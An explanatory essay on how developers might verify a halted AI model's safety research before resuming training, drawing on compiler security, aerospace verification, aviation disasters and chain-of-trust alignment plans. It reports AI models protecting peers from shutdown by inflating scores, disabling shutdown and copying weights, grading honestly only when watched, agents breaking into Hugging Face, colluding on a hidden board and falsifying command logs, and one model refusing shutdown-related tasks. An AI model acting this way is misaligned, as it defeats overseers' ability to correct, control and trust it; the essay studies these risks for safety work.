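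All seven models protected the other model at significant rates. Their methods included inflating its scores to keep it above the shutdown threshold, disabling the shutdown mechanism and copying its weights to another server. Gemini 3 Flash disabled the mechanism in 99.7% of trials when it had a history of good relations with the other model. In some cases a model graded accurately when it thought people were watching and inflated the scores when it thought they were not.

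Claude Haiku 4.5 instead openly refused tasks that would lead to a shutdown and argued that the other model deserved an appeal. This is a much smaller problem for a developer, who can tell from a refusal that nobody has checked the work.

Dawn Song, who led the research, said her team did not know why the models did this. The models may have been playing a role or repeating patterns from their training data. The scenarios were set in an invented company called OpenBrain, a name also used in *AI 2027*, a widely read fictional scenario, so some models may have recognised the setting as fiction. But the team also ran the file-management scenarios in ordinary commercial agent software, and Gemini 3.1 Pro frequently copied the weights there.

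Google DeepMind had found that models in earlier experiments rarely tried to save themselves unless the prompt stressed the importance of their goal. According to Kahn, Song said her team's prompts contained no such language.

Developers have since released newer models, so these rates may not apply to the checker a developer is considering. The developer could test that checker by giving it the same flawed work twice, once with a note that a bad grade would lead to the author's shutdown and once without. Any difference in the grades would measure the bias directly, unless the checker recognised the test. For the real review, the developer could hide who wrote the work and what depends on the grade. The writing style may still identify the author after its name is removed, so another model could rewrite the text first.

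### A second compiler

Computer security has a more encouraging precedent. A compiler turns source code, which people can read, into an executable, which a computer can run. Ken Thompson described how a corrupted compiler could secretly add malicious code to the programs it compiles, including new versions of itself. Someone could read all of the compiler's source code and find nothing wrong, because the malicious code is only in the executable.

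Wheeler, in *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling* (2009), showed how to detect this with a second compiler. In the simplest case, where the suspect compiler is supposed to have compiled itself, the check has three steps:

1. Compile the suspect compiler's source code with the second compiler.
2. Use the resulting program to compile the same source code again.
3. Compare the new executable with the suspect one, bit by bit.

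The program from the first step will usually differ from the suspect executable, because two compilers translate the same code differently. But if the suspect compiler has not been tampered with, both programs behave as the source code specifies, so they should produce identical output when they compile that source code. An exact match shows that the source code accurately describes the suspect executable. Wheeler proved this formally and demonstrated the method on four compilers, including one he had deliberately corrupted.

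The second compiler could contain malicious code of its own, as long as that code did not affect this check. An attacker would have to corrupt both compilers in compatible ways, and the defender can choose the second one after the attack. A developer can likewise choose its checkers only after the halted model has finished its work, so that the model cannot tailor a flaw to them.

This method needs an exact comparison, though, which most of a safety case doesn't allow. Two honest assessments of the same experiment may differ, so a difference need not indicate sabotage, and two models that share a mistake may agree. Passing Wheeler's test shows only that people can find out what a compiler does by reading its source code, not that the compiler is harmless. A trained model has no source code that explains its behaviour in this way. The comparison works best for calculations, where new code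 written by a second model should give the same numbers.

### Falling back on an older model

After a halt, the developer could return to the last model that it had no particular reason to distrust. *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues, describes a fictional company that does this. The company's most capable system, Agent-4, is working on aligning its successor and secretly intends to make it loyal to Agent-4. Copies of the weaker Agent-3 monitor Agent-4 and help raise the alarm. In one of the scenario's two endings, the company shuts Agent-4 down, goes back to older models and builds a successor whose reasoning people can read.

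The story illustrates the appeal of using an older, less capable model as a checker. People have had longer to test it and observe it in use, and it would probably be less able to hide a plan of its own. But a story isn't evidence that a real Agent-3 would notice anything.

But an older model is not necessarily better behaved. In OpenAI's tests, GPT-5.6 Sol fell for traps and misrepresented its coding work more often than the newer Astra, so using Sol to check Astra would have meant relying on the model with the worse record. The developer should therefore choose an older model based on its results on honesty tests and treat age only as a rough guide.

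An older model may also be unable to follow the work. Kim and colleagues used one model's answers as the key for grading others. Such a judge marked down models more accurate than itself, because it counted correct answers as wrong when they differed from its own. It was too generous to weaker models, because it accepted mistakes it shared. A weak checker could similarly reject a halted model's sound research, which would prolong the halt and make the checker's verdicts less informative.

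### When the trusted checker is too weak

A checker can fail by missing a flaw or by deliberately ignoring one. Suppose that a halted model is misaligned and has written a false safety case. If the checker has a probability *t* of covering for it, and would otherwise catch a share *a* of false cases, the share it actually rejects is

*c* = (1 − *t*) × *a*

The figures below are invented. They are again based on a 20% chance of misalignment, and on the assumptions that a copy of a misaligned model always covers for it and that no checker rejects a true case.

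| Checker | Chance of covering for the model (*t*) | Share caught if it tries (*a*) | Share rejected (*c*) | Remaining chance of misalignment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Another copy | 100% | 90% | 0% | 20% |
| Older model | 5% | 50% | 47.5% | 11.6% |
| Model trained for checking | 10% | 70% | 63% | 8.5% |
| Rival's model | 20% | 85% | 68% | 7.4% |

On these figures, the rival's model is the best single checker, although the developer trusts it less than the older model. It would still be better than the older model as long as its chance of covering up was below about 44%. So a developer that always chose the checker it trusted most would sometimes choose a worse one.

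The older model quickly becomes less useful as the work gets harder. If it could catch only a tenth of the false cases, its approval would lower the chance of misalignment from 20% to 18.5%, however honest it was.

Adding a weak checker to a strong one can catch more flaws than adding a second strong one. Suppose two strong checkers each miss 10% of flaws, and their misses have a correlation of 0.5. Together they would miss 5.5%. A strong checker paired with a weak one that misses 55% of flaws would do just as well if their misses were unrelated (0.1 × 0.55 = 5.5%). This condition is hard to meet, because the flaws a strong model misses are often hard ones, which a weak model is likely to miss too. If the weak checker missed all of them, it would add nothing. The developer should therefore look for a weak checker that notices different things, perhaps because its training concentrated on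 one kind of flaw, and plant flaws to confirm that it does.

The developer can also give different jobs to different checkers. Copies of the halted model can search for flaws, which people can then confirm. The older model and the rival's model can decide whether to approve the work. If the figures in the table apply to both models and their failures are unrelated, approval from both would lower the chance of misalignment to about 4%. If only a copy of the halted model can follow a finding, the developer can ask for a simpler demonstration or leave the finding out of the safety case, even if that lengthens the halt.

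## Outside human verification and when it is needed

A developer that checks its halted model with other AI models still picks those models, instructs them and decides what to do with their verdicts. It also has a commercial reason to want training to restart. For some findings, people outside the company will have to do the checking. Engineers who work on software for spacecraft and submarines have spent decades working out how independent such checkers need to be.

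### Three kinds of independence

These engineers call the practice independent verification and validation. Verification checks that software matches its specification, and validation checks that it does what its users need. The National Academies' *Independent Verification and Validation of Critical Software*, part of a review of the Space Shuttle's software, describes technical, managerial and financial independence.

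Checkers have technical independence if they took no part in building the system and form their own view of it. They should also use their own tools. If that is impractical, they should run extra tests on the developer's tools, because a fault in a shared tool could hide a fault in the software.

Managerial independence means that the checkers belong to a separate organisation and decide for themselves what to examine, how to examine it and which problems to pursue. They should report to the developers and the project's managers at the same time, so that the developers cannot tone down the findings first.

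The checkers are financially independent only if someone outside the project controls their budget. Otherwise a project that is running late could spend the money on something else.

When a company checks its own software, the check has less technical, managerial and financial independence. The engineering association IEEE (2005) warns in an older edition of its software verification standard that in-house checkers may share the assumptions that hid an error from the developers. Colleagues may also press them to test less aggressively, and managers may divert their budget to solving development problems.

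NASA's *SWE-141*, a rule for the agency's most important projects, requires checkers who are independent in all three ways and have no actual or perceived conflict of interest. NASA reports that new tools and perspectives revealed problems in the Space Shuttle and the International Space Station well after both had entered service, even though its best engineers had worked on them.

Independence can slow the work down. The US Air Force told the National Academies' committee that the further its checkers were from the development team, the longer they took to get information back to it. In engineering, "embedded" checkers sit with the developers and report to the same managers. They are faster, but the National Academies consider them barely independent. AI companies use the same word for evaluators from another organisation who work inside the company. Depending on the terms, those evaluators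 could have quick access and remain independent.

### When the auditor uses the halted model

Engineers wrote these rules for tools such as compilers, which can be faulty but, unlike a language model, can't choose what an auditor reads. Suppose an outside firm asks the halted model to go through 1,000 transcripts of its past work and pick out the 50 that matter most. The firm has its own budget, none of its staff helped to build the model, and nobody at the developer tells them what to look for, but they will read only the 50 transcripts the model picked.

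An auditor who reads the evidence with the halted model's help, or through tools that the model wrote, is not independent of the model. Outside verification of a halted model's evidence therefore has a fourth condition, which is that the auditor uses neither.

Suppose that ten of the 1,000 transcripts contain deception. If the model is honest and good at the task, it will probably select all ten, but if it is hiding them, it will select none. Fifty transcripts drawn at random would include at least one of the ten about 40% of the time, and the auditors would have to read about 260 to raise that to 95%. The model's selection is therefore better than a random sample only if the model is honest, which may be what the auditors are trying to determine.

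The auditors can still accept the model's help in finding deceptive transcripts, because they can confirm each one by reading it. To conclude anything from finding none, they need a random sample or a search that the model didn't design.

Tools the model wrote need similar care. For instance, a search program could skip files without reporting an error. An engineer can rewrite a short program or run it on files whose contents are known.

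It is less clear how far the condition should extend to models related to the halted one, but a related model that took part in the same misconduct is an obvious concern.

### Six days at OpenAI

The investigation of the Hugging Face break-in faced this problem. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes six days of work at OpenAI's offices, over three visits in July and August, by two METR employees and a contractor from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation. They found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep isolated, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned message board. About 700 of the agents joined the attack, mainly to learn how the evaluation's scoring system worked.

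The investigators could read the messages and about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' written reasoning, and they spoke to nine OpenAI researchers. They could not search OpenAI's systems themselves, and they could not question the internal model that accounted for about 95% of the agents, because OpenAI had deactivated it.

OpenAI and the investigators agreed on seven questions, such as which models took part, what their reasoning was and whether they tried to conceal their actions. The agreement did not cover how the behaviour had arisen in training, whether OpenAI's safeguards worked or whether its planned fixes were adequate. These questions matter most to a decision to restart training. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR wanted outsiders to examine causes and countermeasures too, and acknowledged that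 a full investigation could take weeks or months.

OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the report, except a general description of the investigation's scope and terms. The investigators said the company had removed nothing important to their conclusions except where they noted it. They took no payment, but they used about $400,000 of free access to OpenAI's models. They admitted that worries about discouraging companies from inviting outsiders in had affected some of their editing decisions. A financially independent assessor can still need the developer's goodwill to be invited back.

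OpenAI first supplied about 285 transcripts. To check whether the set was complete, the investigators picked 100 messages at random and tried to find the agents that had written them. Fifteen of the messages concerned the attack, and the investigators could trace only three of those to a transcript in the set. OpenAI repeated the check with a larger sample and estimated that the set covered about 30% of the relevant activity. It then provided a set that covered a little over 90% of the activity on the message board.

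In the fuller set, the investigators discovered that some agents had learned to falsify the record of the commands they ran, so that a transcript showed one command while the computer carried out another. At least 96 transcripts, or about 7%, contained falsified entries. All the falsifications the investigators found were small tests, but they could not rule out better-hidden ones.

### An investigation that relied on a participant

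GPT-5.6 Sol did most of the analysis. About 5% of the agents in the attack were running the same model, so the investigators were relying on a model that had taken part in the attack to work out what had happened. Although the model was not mainly responsible for the attack, the investigation still does not meet the fourth condition.

Sol produced more than a thousand pages of analysis, and the investigators often had to defer to it. It made mistakes that took them some time to notice, such as leaving a lot of data out of a draft chart and inventing differences between two sets of transcripts. An early search for deception missed the falsified commands. A later search designed to find them missed several, including some by the agent that started the main message board.

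Sol also tended to adopt the point of view of whichever agent it was reading about. One agent had used stolen credentials to submit malicious code to Hugging Face under an innocuous description. Sol's summary did not make clear that this was deceptive. When the investigators asked a second copy of Sol to review the case, it suggested that the first copy might have made the behaviour sound worse than it was.

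METR found no clear case of Sol lying but was not confident that it would have noticed one. Because METR disclosed this, readers can give more weight to the findings that the investigators checked in other ways. For example, the investigators used Sol to help estimate when each agent had acted, then checked the estimates against the exact times of 20 actions, which they got from OpenAI.

Using another developer's model would have removed the worry about Sol in particular. OpenAI might not have wanted to send confidential transcripts to a competitor, but it could have run an openly available model on its own computers. Such a model would probably have been less capable.

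A reader commenting on *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning*, the version of the report on the forum LessWrong, blamed OpenAI for restrictive terms. The reader wanted investigators to have editorial independence and the kind of access that the National Transportation Safety Board, a US government agency, has after a plane crash. Those changes would have dealt with the limits on scope and the redactions, but investigators would still have had more than a thousand very long transcripts to read.

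### Two aircraft whose safety reviews failed

Aviation has had outside review for much longer, and that review has sometimes failed badly. US law allows the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) to delegate certification work to a manufacturer's employees, and Boeing staff did much of this work for the 737 MAX. The aircraft had new software, called MCAS, that could push its nose down based on a single sensor. Boeing made MCAS more powerful during development, and some of the FAA officials assessing the aircraft did not know about the change. Faulty sensor readings triggered MCAS on flights in October 2018 and March 2019. Both planes crashed, killing 346 people.

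In its final report of September 2020, the House of Representatives' transportation committee found that Boeing had been warned about MCAS in 2012. A test pilot in a simulator had taken more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated by mistake, and considered the result catastrophic. Boeing's safety analysis assumed that pilots would react in about four seconds. Some of the Boeing employees authorised to act for the FAA knew about the test but did not tell the agency.

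Delegation had been common for decades while flying became much safer, so it cannot be the whole explanation. But the FAA relied on Boeing to report bad results and late changes, and it could hardly ask about changes it didn't know about. Outside reviewers of a training halt would need test results directly from the people or systems that produced them, and would need to know about any change the developer made after their review.

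In September 2006, a Nimrod, a British military aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after refuelling in the air, and all 14 people on board died. BAE Systems had prepared a safety case for the fleet with the Ministry of Defence, and QinetiQ had acted as independent adviser. Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the official review, reported in 2009 that BAE Systems had left about 40% of the hazards open and another 30% unclassified. QinetiQ had approved the work without reading BAE Systems' reports.

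Haddon-Cave blamed a widespread belief that the Nimrod was safe anyway because it had flown for more than 30 years. People who think they already know the answer are unlikely to look hard for evidence against it. Feakins and colleagues use the term "paper safety" for safety cases that only confirm what everyone has already decided.

QinetiQ was a separate company, but its independence was of no use if it did not read the evidence. Reviewers might become complacent in the same way about a developer with a popular model and a clean test record, and the thousands of pages that a halted model can produce would give them another reason to skim. The developer could ask them to record what they read and which results they reproduced, so that others can tell whether they reviewed the evidence or only signed off on it.

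### Who decides when to resume

In drug trials, one party supplies the evidence for resuming and another makes the decision. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can impose a clinical hold, which delays a trial or suspends one that is under way, for example if the trial would expose people to an unreasonable risk of serious harm. The FDA explains what is wrong, and the trial's sponsor, usually the drug's manufacturer, sends a response with any data the agency requested. The FDA has 30 days to answer a complete response, and the sponsor cannot resume the trial until the agency agrees.

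The FDA accepts data from a trial's sponsor even though the sponsor has an obvious interest in the result. It can do so because it makes the decision itself, can demand more evidence and can inspect the trial's records, and because lying to it is a crime. A developer that halts training under its own policy, however, usually both supplies the evidence and decides whether it is good enough.

Copying this system would leave some problems unsolved. The FDA can rely on well-established methods, such as randomly assigning patients to a drug or a placebo, but nobody has an equally trusted test for scheming. A halted model, unlike a drug, could also help write up its own trial. If it had produced the data, a regulator would have to consider the model's reliability as well as the company's.

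### What current rules ask of outside assessors

AI companies have recently accepted more outside assessment, but most of it concerns model releases. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is among the more detailed arrangements. Companies sign it voluntarily to help show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. They agree to have qualified, independent evaluators test their most powerful models, unless a model is similar to one already judged safe enough or no suitable evaluator is available.

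Signatories also agree to continue developing such a model only if they judge its risks acceptable. This commitment could apply to a restart after a halt. However, each company makes that judgement itself, and the outside evaluators have no veto.

In September 2026, Anthropic committed to embedding third-party evaluators in the company, and Altman said OpenAI would do the same. According to the Associated Press, the White House accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board. The accord is voluntary, so an auditor who objected to a restart could not use it to block the restart.

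The federal government also reviews models before release. Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026) reports that an order signed in June asks companies for a month of access to advanced models before release, down from 90 days in an earlier draft. The framework for these reviews was still confidential in September, when ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) asked the president to publish it. While it remains confidential, outsiders cannot tell what the reviewers examine or whether they use the developer's own model to do it.

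As far as their public terms show, none of these arrangements requires an outsider to approve restarting training or restricts how an auditor may use AI. A developer would apparently break no commitment by hiring an auditor who read all the evidence with the halted model's help.

### Deciding who should check a finding

Outside experts are scarce, so a developer needs a way to decide where to use them. The table below is this reference's own synthesis and does not come from any regulator or standard. It uses four questions: what the model did, how others can check the finding, whether the halt casts doubt on the model's honesty, and whether the developer could undo the effects of a mistake.

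| Model's role | How others can check the finding | Doubt about honesty? | Can a mistake be undone? | Who should check, at a minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool or author | With a proof-checking program | Yes or no | Yes | The program, and staff who compare the formal claim with the real system |
| Tool or author | With a proof-checking program | Yes or no | No | The program, and outside people who make that comparison |
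| Tool or author | By repeating the work | No | Yes | Another AI model, with staff reviewing a sample |
| Tool or author | By repeating the work | Yes | Yes | Staff, using new code and new data |
| Tool or author | By repeating the work | Yes or no | No | Outside people |
| Tool or author | Only by expert judgement | No | Yes | Staff who had no part in the work |
| Tool or author | Only by expert judgement | Yes | Yes | Outside people |
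| Tool or author | Only by expert judgement | Yes or no | No | Outside people with the power to keep the halt in place |
| Judge | Any | Yes or no | Yes or no | Ignore the model's grade, and use the row that fits the work it graded |

"Outside people" means people who meet all four conditions of independence. A model that was only the subject of a test has not supplied a finding, so the questions apply to whoever designed and ran the test. A developer that does not know whether its model is honest, which will be common after a capability halt, should answer "yes" to the question about doubt.

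Suppose the halted model writes a machine-checked proof that no program in a sandbox can reach the internet. The checking program determines whether the proof is valid, but someone still has to check that the network described in the proof matches the real one. The developer's own engineers can do this check before a small run whose results the company could discard. Outside engineers should do it if the sandbox is meant to hold a model that might do permanent damage by escaping.

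An experiment is harder to verify. Suppose the model wrote the code for a test of a new training method, ran it and concluded that the method halves the rate of deception. If the model was halted for hiding misconduct, the developer's staff should at least repeat the experiment with their own code and check the developer's logs for runs the model did not mention. Outside people should do both before the developer takes a step it cannot undo.

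Someone has to judge whether a lower score on that test means that a much larger model will be honest, so the developer should treat that judgement as a separate finding and use a lower row of the table for it. Many findings will need to be split in this way, and the part that is easy to check may be the less important one.

If the model wrote and graded a whole safety case, the developer should disregard the grade. Parts of the case may be proofs or experiments that others can check as described above, but the overall argument needs expert judgement. When the model's honesty is in doubt, people outside the developer should assess the argument, even if the next step is small. If the step is also irreversible, they should be able to stop the step, as the FDA can stop a clinical trial.

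The table has no limits for how much doubt or damage is acceptable. A developer that wants to restart training will be tempted to set lenient ones, so it would be better to have someone else set them, or to write them down before the model starts work.

### If people are too slow or cannot follow the work

One objection is that people cannot do what the table requires. METR says it could not have carried out its investigation in the time available without AI. Many of the transcripts were millions of tokens long. Even if they had averaged only one million tokens, or about 750,000 words, one person reading 250 words a minute would have needed 50 hours to read each one and more than 30 years of full-time work to read all 1,300.

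Checking a random sample takes less work. In the earlier example, the auditors had to read 260 transcripts for a 95% chance of finding at least one of the ten that contained deception. At 50 hours per transcript, that is 13,000 hours, or about four months for a team of 20. That is a long time to halt training, but it may be reasonable before an irreversible step. It would be excessive before a small run, and the table does not require it there.

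Auditors can save time by having AI search for problems, provided that the halted model does not control the search. They can plant signs of deception in transcripts and compare how well several models from different developers find them. They can then read a random sample of what the best model does not flag, in case all of the models miss the same things.

More time will not help if the work is beyond people's understanding. An outside expert who cannot follow an argument might approve it because it looks impressive, and that approval would be worth no more than QinetiQ's. Another AI model could explain the argument in simpler terms, but it might explain away a flaw. To find out whether the explanations help, the developer could give experts several arguments, some with planted errors, and count how many errors they catch with and without an explanation. The explanations are useful if experts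 catch 30% of the errors without them and 70% with them, but they make the review worse if experts only become more confident.

Some arguments may be impossible for any person to check even with this help, although a rival's model finds nothing wrong with them. A developer could reasonably act on such an argument when it can undo the result, and learn from what happens. If the step is irreversible, training would stay halted according to the table, possibly for a long time. Competitors might overtake the developer in the meantime, perhaps with less careful methods. That could be a reason to restart anyway, but the developer should then say that it is taking a risk, not that the evidence has shown the restart to be safe.

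## Whether trust can pass from a halted model to its successor

Lifting a halt lets the developer train a new model, which neither the developer nor outside reviewers can test in advance. Even after a flawless investigation of the halted model, people would still have to work out how much of what they had learned applied to its successor.

People could do that research themselves. A more ambitious plan is for the halted model to do much of it, and for its successor to do the same for the next model. If this works, good grounds for trusting one model could eventually become grounds for trusting a much more capable one.

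### A chain of models

Bowkis and colleagues describe the plan as a series of agents, starting with Agent 0. Copies of Agent 0 work with human researchers on how to align Agent 1, and together they estimate how likely Agent 1 is to be scheming. If the risk looks low enough, the developer deploys Agent 1, which joins the team that assesses Agent 2. People hand over more of the research with each generation.

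The team has to estimate both whether Agent 1 is scheming and whether people will be able to judge its research, because Agent 1 will help to assess Agent 2. If nobody could evaluate that research, the chain of trust would break even if Agent 1 were honest.

Jan Leike, then at OpenAI, proposed an early version in 2022. He wanted to build a "minimal viable product" for alignment, a business term for the simplest usable version of a product. This would be an AI system that could do alignment research about as well as the best human experts. It would need to be good enough to help align a more capable system, but it would not have to be superhuman or perfectly aligned.

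Joshua Clymer, an AI safety researcher, published a related plan in 2025. In his discussion of it, *How might we safely pass the buck to AI*, he imagines a model that faithfully imitates a top researcher doing three months of work. Copies of it build and test a model that can imitate six months of work, and so on. After 12 doublings, the latest model could do 3 × 2¹² months of work, or 1,024 years. The people at the start could not control that model, but Clymer argues they could have good reason to trust it, because each model would have checked a successor only a little more capable than itself.

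The plan has two main premises. The initial model must be trustworthy, by which Bowkis and colleagues mean that it is not scheming, and each gap in capability must be small enough that one model can do the research needed to align the next.

### What a halt does to the two premises

Misconduct that leads to a halt directly undermines the first premise. If the halted model is scheming, it can sabotage the research on its successor. Bowkis and colleagues set this danger aside, but a developer with a halted model often can't. After a capability halt, the developer may have no evidence against the first premise and little evidence for it.

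The developer could start the chain from an older model that it has better reason to trust. But an older model is further behind the planned successor in capability, which makes the second premise harder to satisfy. To avoid this problem, the developer could first have the older model help build a replacement for the halted one, at about the same level of capability, before anyone trains something stronger. This would take longer, but each step in capability would be smaller.

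Capability halts also cast doubt on the second premise. If a model turns out to be more dangerous than its developer expected, the gap between it and its predecessor was probably larger than the developer thought, and the gap between it and its successor may be too. The developer can choose a shorter training run, but it can't directly choose how much more capable the resulting model will be.

A small gap in ability can have large consequences. If escaping from a sandbox takes five separate exploits, a model that can find only four of them can't get out, but one that can find all five can, even if the two models score almost the same on every other test.

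A halted model can contribute to the first step even if no one trusts it. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* describes how the company used its strongest models to attack its own containment. Fixing the weaknesses these models find makes the next training run safer, but it does not show that the model that run produces will be fit to help assess its successor.

### Ten steps

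Suppose that each step has a 98% chance of producing a trustworthy successor, provided that the model before it was trustworthy. If the steps fail independently, the chance that ten in a row succeed is

0.98¹⁰ ≈ 82%

| Chance that each step succeeds | Chance that 10 steps all succeed | Chance that 20 steps all succeed |
|---|---|---|
| 99.9% | 99% | 98% |
| 99% | 90% | 82% |
| 98% | 82% | 67% |
| 95% | 60% | 36% |

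These figures assume that the first model is trustworthy. If there is a 20% chance that it is misaligned, as in the earlier examples, the chance of ten trustworthy successors falls from 82% to about 65%. Doubt about the halted model can therefore reduce that chance as much as all ten steps together.

One failure also corrupts the steps after it. If Agent 3 is scheming, its assessment of Agent 4 is worthless, and it may try to give Agent 4 the same hidden objective. Because failures carry forward, a 2% chance of failure at each step gives the tenth model about an 18% chance of being untrustworthy, and that model is also the one that could do the most damage.

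This can happen without scheming. Transformer's *Can we ever trust AI to watch over itself?* compares the chain to the telephone game, in which a message changes as it is whispered from person to person. "Check your work carefully" might become "make your work look carefully checked". A model that had learned the second instruction would pass on its blind spots while appearing conscientious.

Clymer suggests that some errors might shrink instead of spreading, although he does not know whether this would happen in practice. He compares a model's good behaviour to a ball in a bowl, which rolls back to the middle after a small push. On this view, a trustworthy model that noticed slight faults in its successor would repair them, so the chance of success would not have to fall with every step. But a hard enough push would knock the ball out of the bowl. A scheming model would have reason to preserve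 a fault, and after a halt for misconduct, the developer has to consider that the halted model may no longer be trustworthy enough to repair its successor's faults.

Checks from outside the chain can make up for much of this. Suppose people who do not rely on any of the models test each new one and catch 90% of the failures, and the developer discards any model that fails the test and repeats the step. The chance of ten trustworthy successors then rises from 82% to about 98%. If the checkers catch 90% of failures at the first step, but that rate falls by ten percentage points at each later step because the models become harder to understand, the chance is about 89%.

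If the 2% risk came entirely from one assumption that all ten steps shared, rather than from independent causes, the whole chain would succeed 98% of the time. But if that assumption were false, every step would fail together, and no later model would be able to detect it.

A developer that lifts a halt needs to justify only the next step and can halt again afterwards. The ten-step figure matters if the first approval turns the later ones into a formality, or if each new model does more of the work of approving its successor.

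### Carlsmith's case for trying

In *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), Carlsmith argues that people have "a real shot" at making this sort of plan work. They would have to evaluate the research, deal with scheming, and put in enough time, staff and computing power. He thinks they could plausibly fail at any of these.

He is optimistic mostly about research that people can test by experiment, which he thinks they can judge about as well as biology or physics. He is more worried about conceptual research, such as choosing an overall strategy or making a safety case, because people can evaluate it only by thinking and arguing. He would therefore automate the experimental work first and use a great deal of it to learn how AI can help people judge the conceptual work. For example, researchers could leave recent results in string theory out of a model's training data, then see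 whether physicists from other fields can use the model to reproduce them.

This order is meant to avoid a circular dependency. If building the first trustworthy AI researcher required a lot of conceptual work that only such a researcher could do, nobody could begin. Carlsmith is cautiously optimistic that building the first one mostly requires experimental research, although its safety case would still involve some conceptual judgement.

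A halted model could do much of this experimental work, and the halt would give people time to check it. But if the model might be scheming, Carlsmith says that relying on its research "should scare us", and that developers should first look for another plan, such as holding back capabilities, which a training halt already partly does. If a developer used the model anyway, Carlsmith would want very strong checks on its output, ways to tell whether it was withholding its best work, and barriers against other dangerous actions, such as copying itself elsewhere. He would also want the arrangement to be temporary and aimed at producing enough research to rule out scheming in later models.

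Under those conditions, the experimental work no longer depends on the first premise, because nobody has to trust the model, but the conceptual work still does. Deciding whether experiments on the halted model also apply to its successor is conceptual work, so a suspect model is least suited to the hardest part of extending the evidence.

Carlsmith also suggests studying how well behaviour carries over from easier tasks to harder ones. If a model trained on simple physics problems also does well on moderately difficult ones, that is some evidence about how it will do on problems too difficult for people to grade. A developer could test the chain of models in a similar way by giving an older model only the information available before the halted model existed, asking it to predict how the halted model would behave, and comparing the prediction with the halted model's actual behaviour.

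But a developer would have too few past cases to establish a figure like 98%. Five correct predictions out of five would let it be 95% confident only that the method works at least 55% of the time. To be equally confident of 98%, it would need 149 correct predictions out of 149, and no company has trained anywhere near that many generations of frontier models. Any such figure for a real chain would therefore be mostly a judgement, and the developer should not let the halted model make it.

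### The argument that people are too slow

Many supporters of the plan think that relying on people alone would be worse, though they don't claim that the plan is very safe. If AI speeds up the work of making models more capable while human researchers do all the safety work, safety work will fall behind. According to Transformer, about 100 people worked full-time on catastrophic risks from AI when OpenAI introduced its first GPT model, and about six times as many did by 2025, still a small fraction of all AI researchers. A model that works ten times as fast as a person could do as much research in a six-month halt as a person does in five years.

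A halt weakens this argument, because the developer has stopped training the more capable models that safety research was struggling to keep up with. Most of the remaining time pressure comes from other developers. Suppose people would need three years to show a successor was safe, and the nearest rival is nine months behind. If only one company halts, the rival will overtake it long before the research is finished. If both halt, the three years will delay any benefits from the next models, but neither company will gain a lead by being less careful.

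Carlsmith regards a long global pause as one of the main alternatives to automating the research, but thinks it would be unwise to count on one. Ryan Greenblatt, the chief scientist of Redwood Research, told Transformer that if progress speeds up, "you don't have better options". They may be right, and that would be a reason to accept help from a halted model, but it wouldn't make the model's conclusions more likely to be true.

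The model's speed also helps less when experts have to review the results, because they work far more slowly than the model. Speed helps most with work that people or programs can check quickly.

### Delegating without verifying

Another view is that developers should ask under what conditions they can safely delegate alignment research to a model, rather than how to verify that the model is aligned enough to do it. Scientists regularly rely on results they have no time to replicate. They can do so partly because other people can challenge the work and hold its authors responsible.

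This argument is most persuasive for the task of deciding what counts as misalignment. Once someone has specified a kind of bad behaviour, others can check whether a model shows it. But there is no independent standard for checking the specification, and general principles never settle every case. If developers insisted on verifying a model's alignment before letting it work on the specification, they might never be able to start. On this view, it is enough for the model to apply imperfect principles sensibly, behave predictably in unusual cases, and accept correction.

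A halted model may have trouble meeting those conditions. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face without anyone's authorisation, so it would be hard to call them predictable in unusual cases. People can also correct only the mistakes they find, and mistakes are hard to find if a model behaves better when it recognises a test. The developer would have to look for hidden mistakes before calling the model correctable, which brings back much of the verification that the argument was supposed to make unnecessary.

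Another proposal is to delegate a task to the model when it is more capable and more trustworthy than the people it would replace. This seems fair, since human researchers are not perfectly reliable either. But the developer would need to measure trustworthiness. Researchers told Transformer that they knew of no public benchmark for whether a model is aligned enough to do safety research independently, and of no agreement about what would be good enough.

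The delegation argument is right that a developer can trust a model with some tasks and not others. A developer needs very little trust in a halted model to let it look for holes in a sandbox, but a great deal to let it define what would count as misalignment in its successor, because a lenient definition could make every later test easier to pass.

### Critics who reject the plan

Some critics think the plan fails at the first step. In the discussion of Clymer's proposal, Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on AI alignment, asks how people who cannot tell good alignment arguments from bad ones could train a model to produce good ones. He imagines a foundation that in 2020, mainly out of social conformity, expects human-level AI in 2050. The foundation trains a model only on its own writing, and its judges reward essays that reassure them. Yudkowsky doubts that this training could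 ever produce a model that tells the foundation it is wrong.

Another commenter in *How might we safely pass the buck to AI* objects that many researchers working for three months cannot always do what one could do in six, because some work has to happen in sequence. Combining safe parts also does not guarantee a safe whole. Clymer concedes that his example is probably very inefficient. He instead expects developers to use tasks with checkable answers to train models slightly more capable than people, and to add a little training on tasks that people judge with AI assistance. His critics reply that this relies on good performance carrying over to alignment research, where answers are harder to check.

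Leike's proposal met a similar objection, because it assumes that judging alignment ideas is easier than coming up with them. In *A minimal viable product for alignment*, one commenter supposes that 2²⁰⁰ proposals would look promising to a human reviewer, but only 2¹⁰⁰ of them would work. Almost every promising proposal would then be wrong, and choosing the ones that looked best would not help, though the commenter thinks there may be another way to find the good ones. A defender of the plan answers that if people cannot recognise good proposals, they will also have trouble with proposals written by humans. Leike doubts that people could reliably reject every bad proposal on their own, but he is fairly optimistic about what they could do with help from AI.

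A halt for misconduct strengthens the critics' case. People reviewing a colleague's work usually have some reason to think the colleague was trying to get it right. Carlsmith points out that this makes the work easier to judge, since a review that catches honest mistakes may miss deliberate ones. After misconduct, the developer can no longer assume that its model was trying to get the work right, so the same review is weaker evidence that the work is sound.

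The critics also ask what a developer should do after it detects scheming. It could train the model until the signs disappear, but this might only teach the model to hide them, and the developer would struggle to tell which had happened. One critic in the discussion of Clymer's plan concludes that the natural response is to stop, but a developer that has already halted training still has to decide what to do next.

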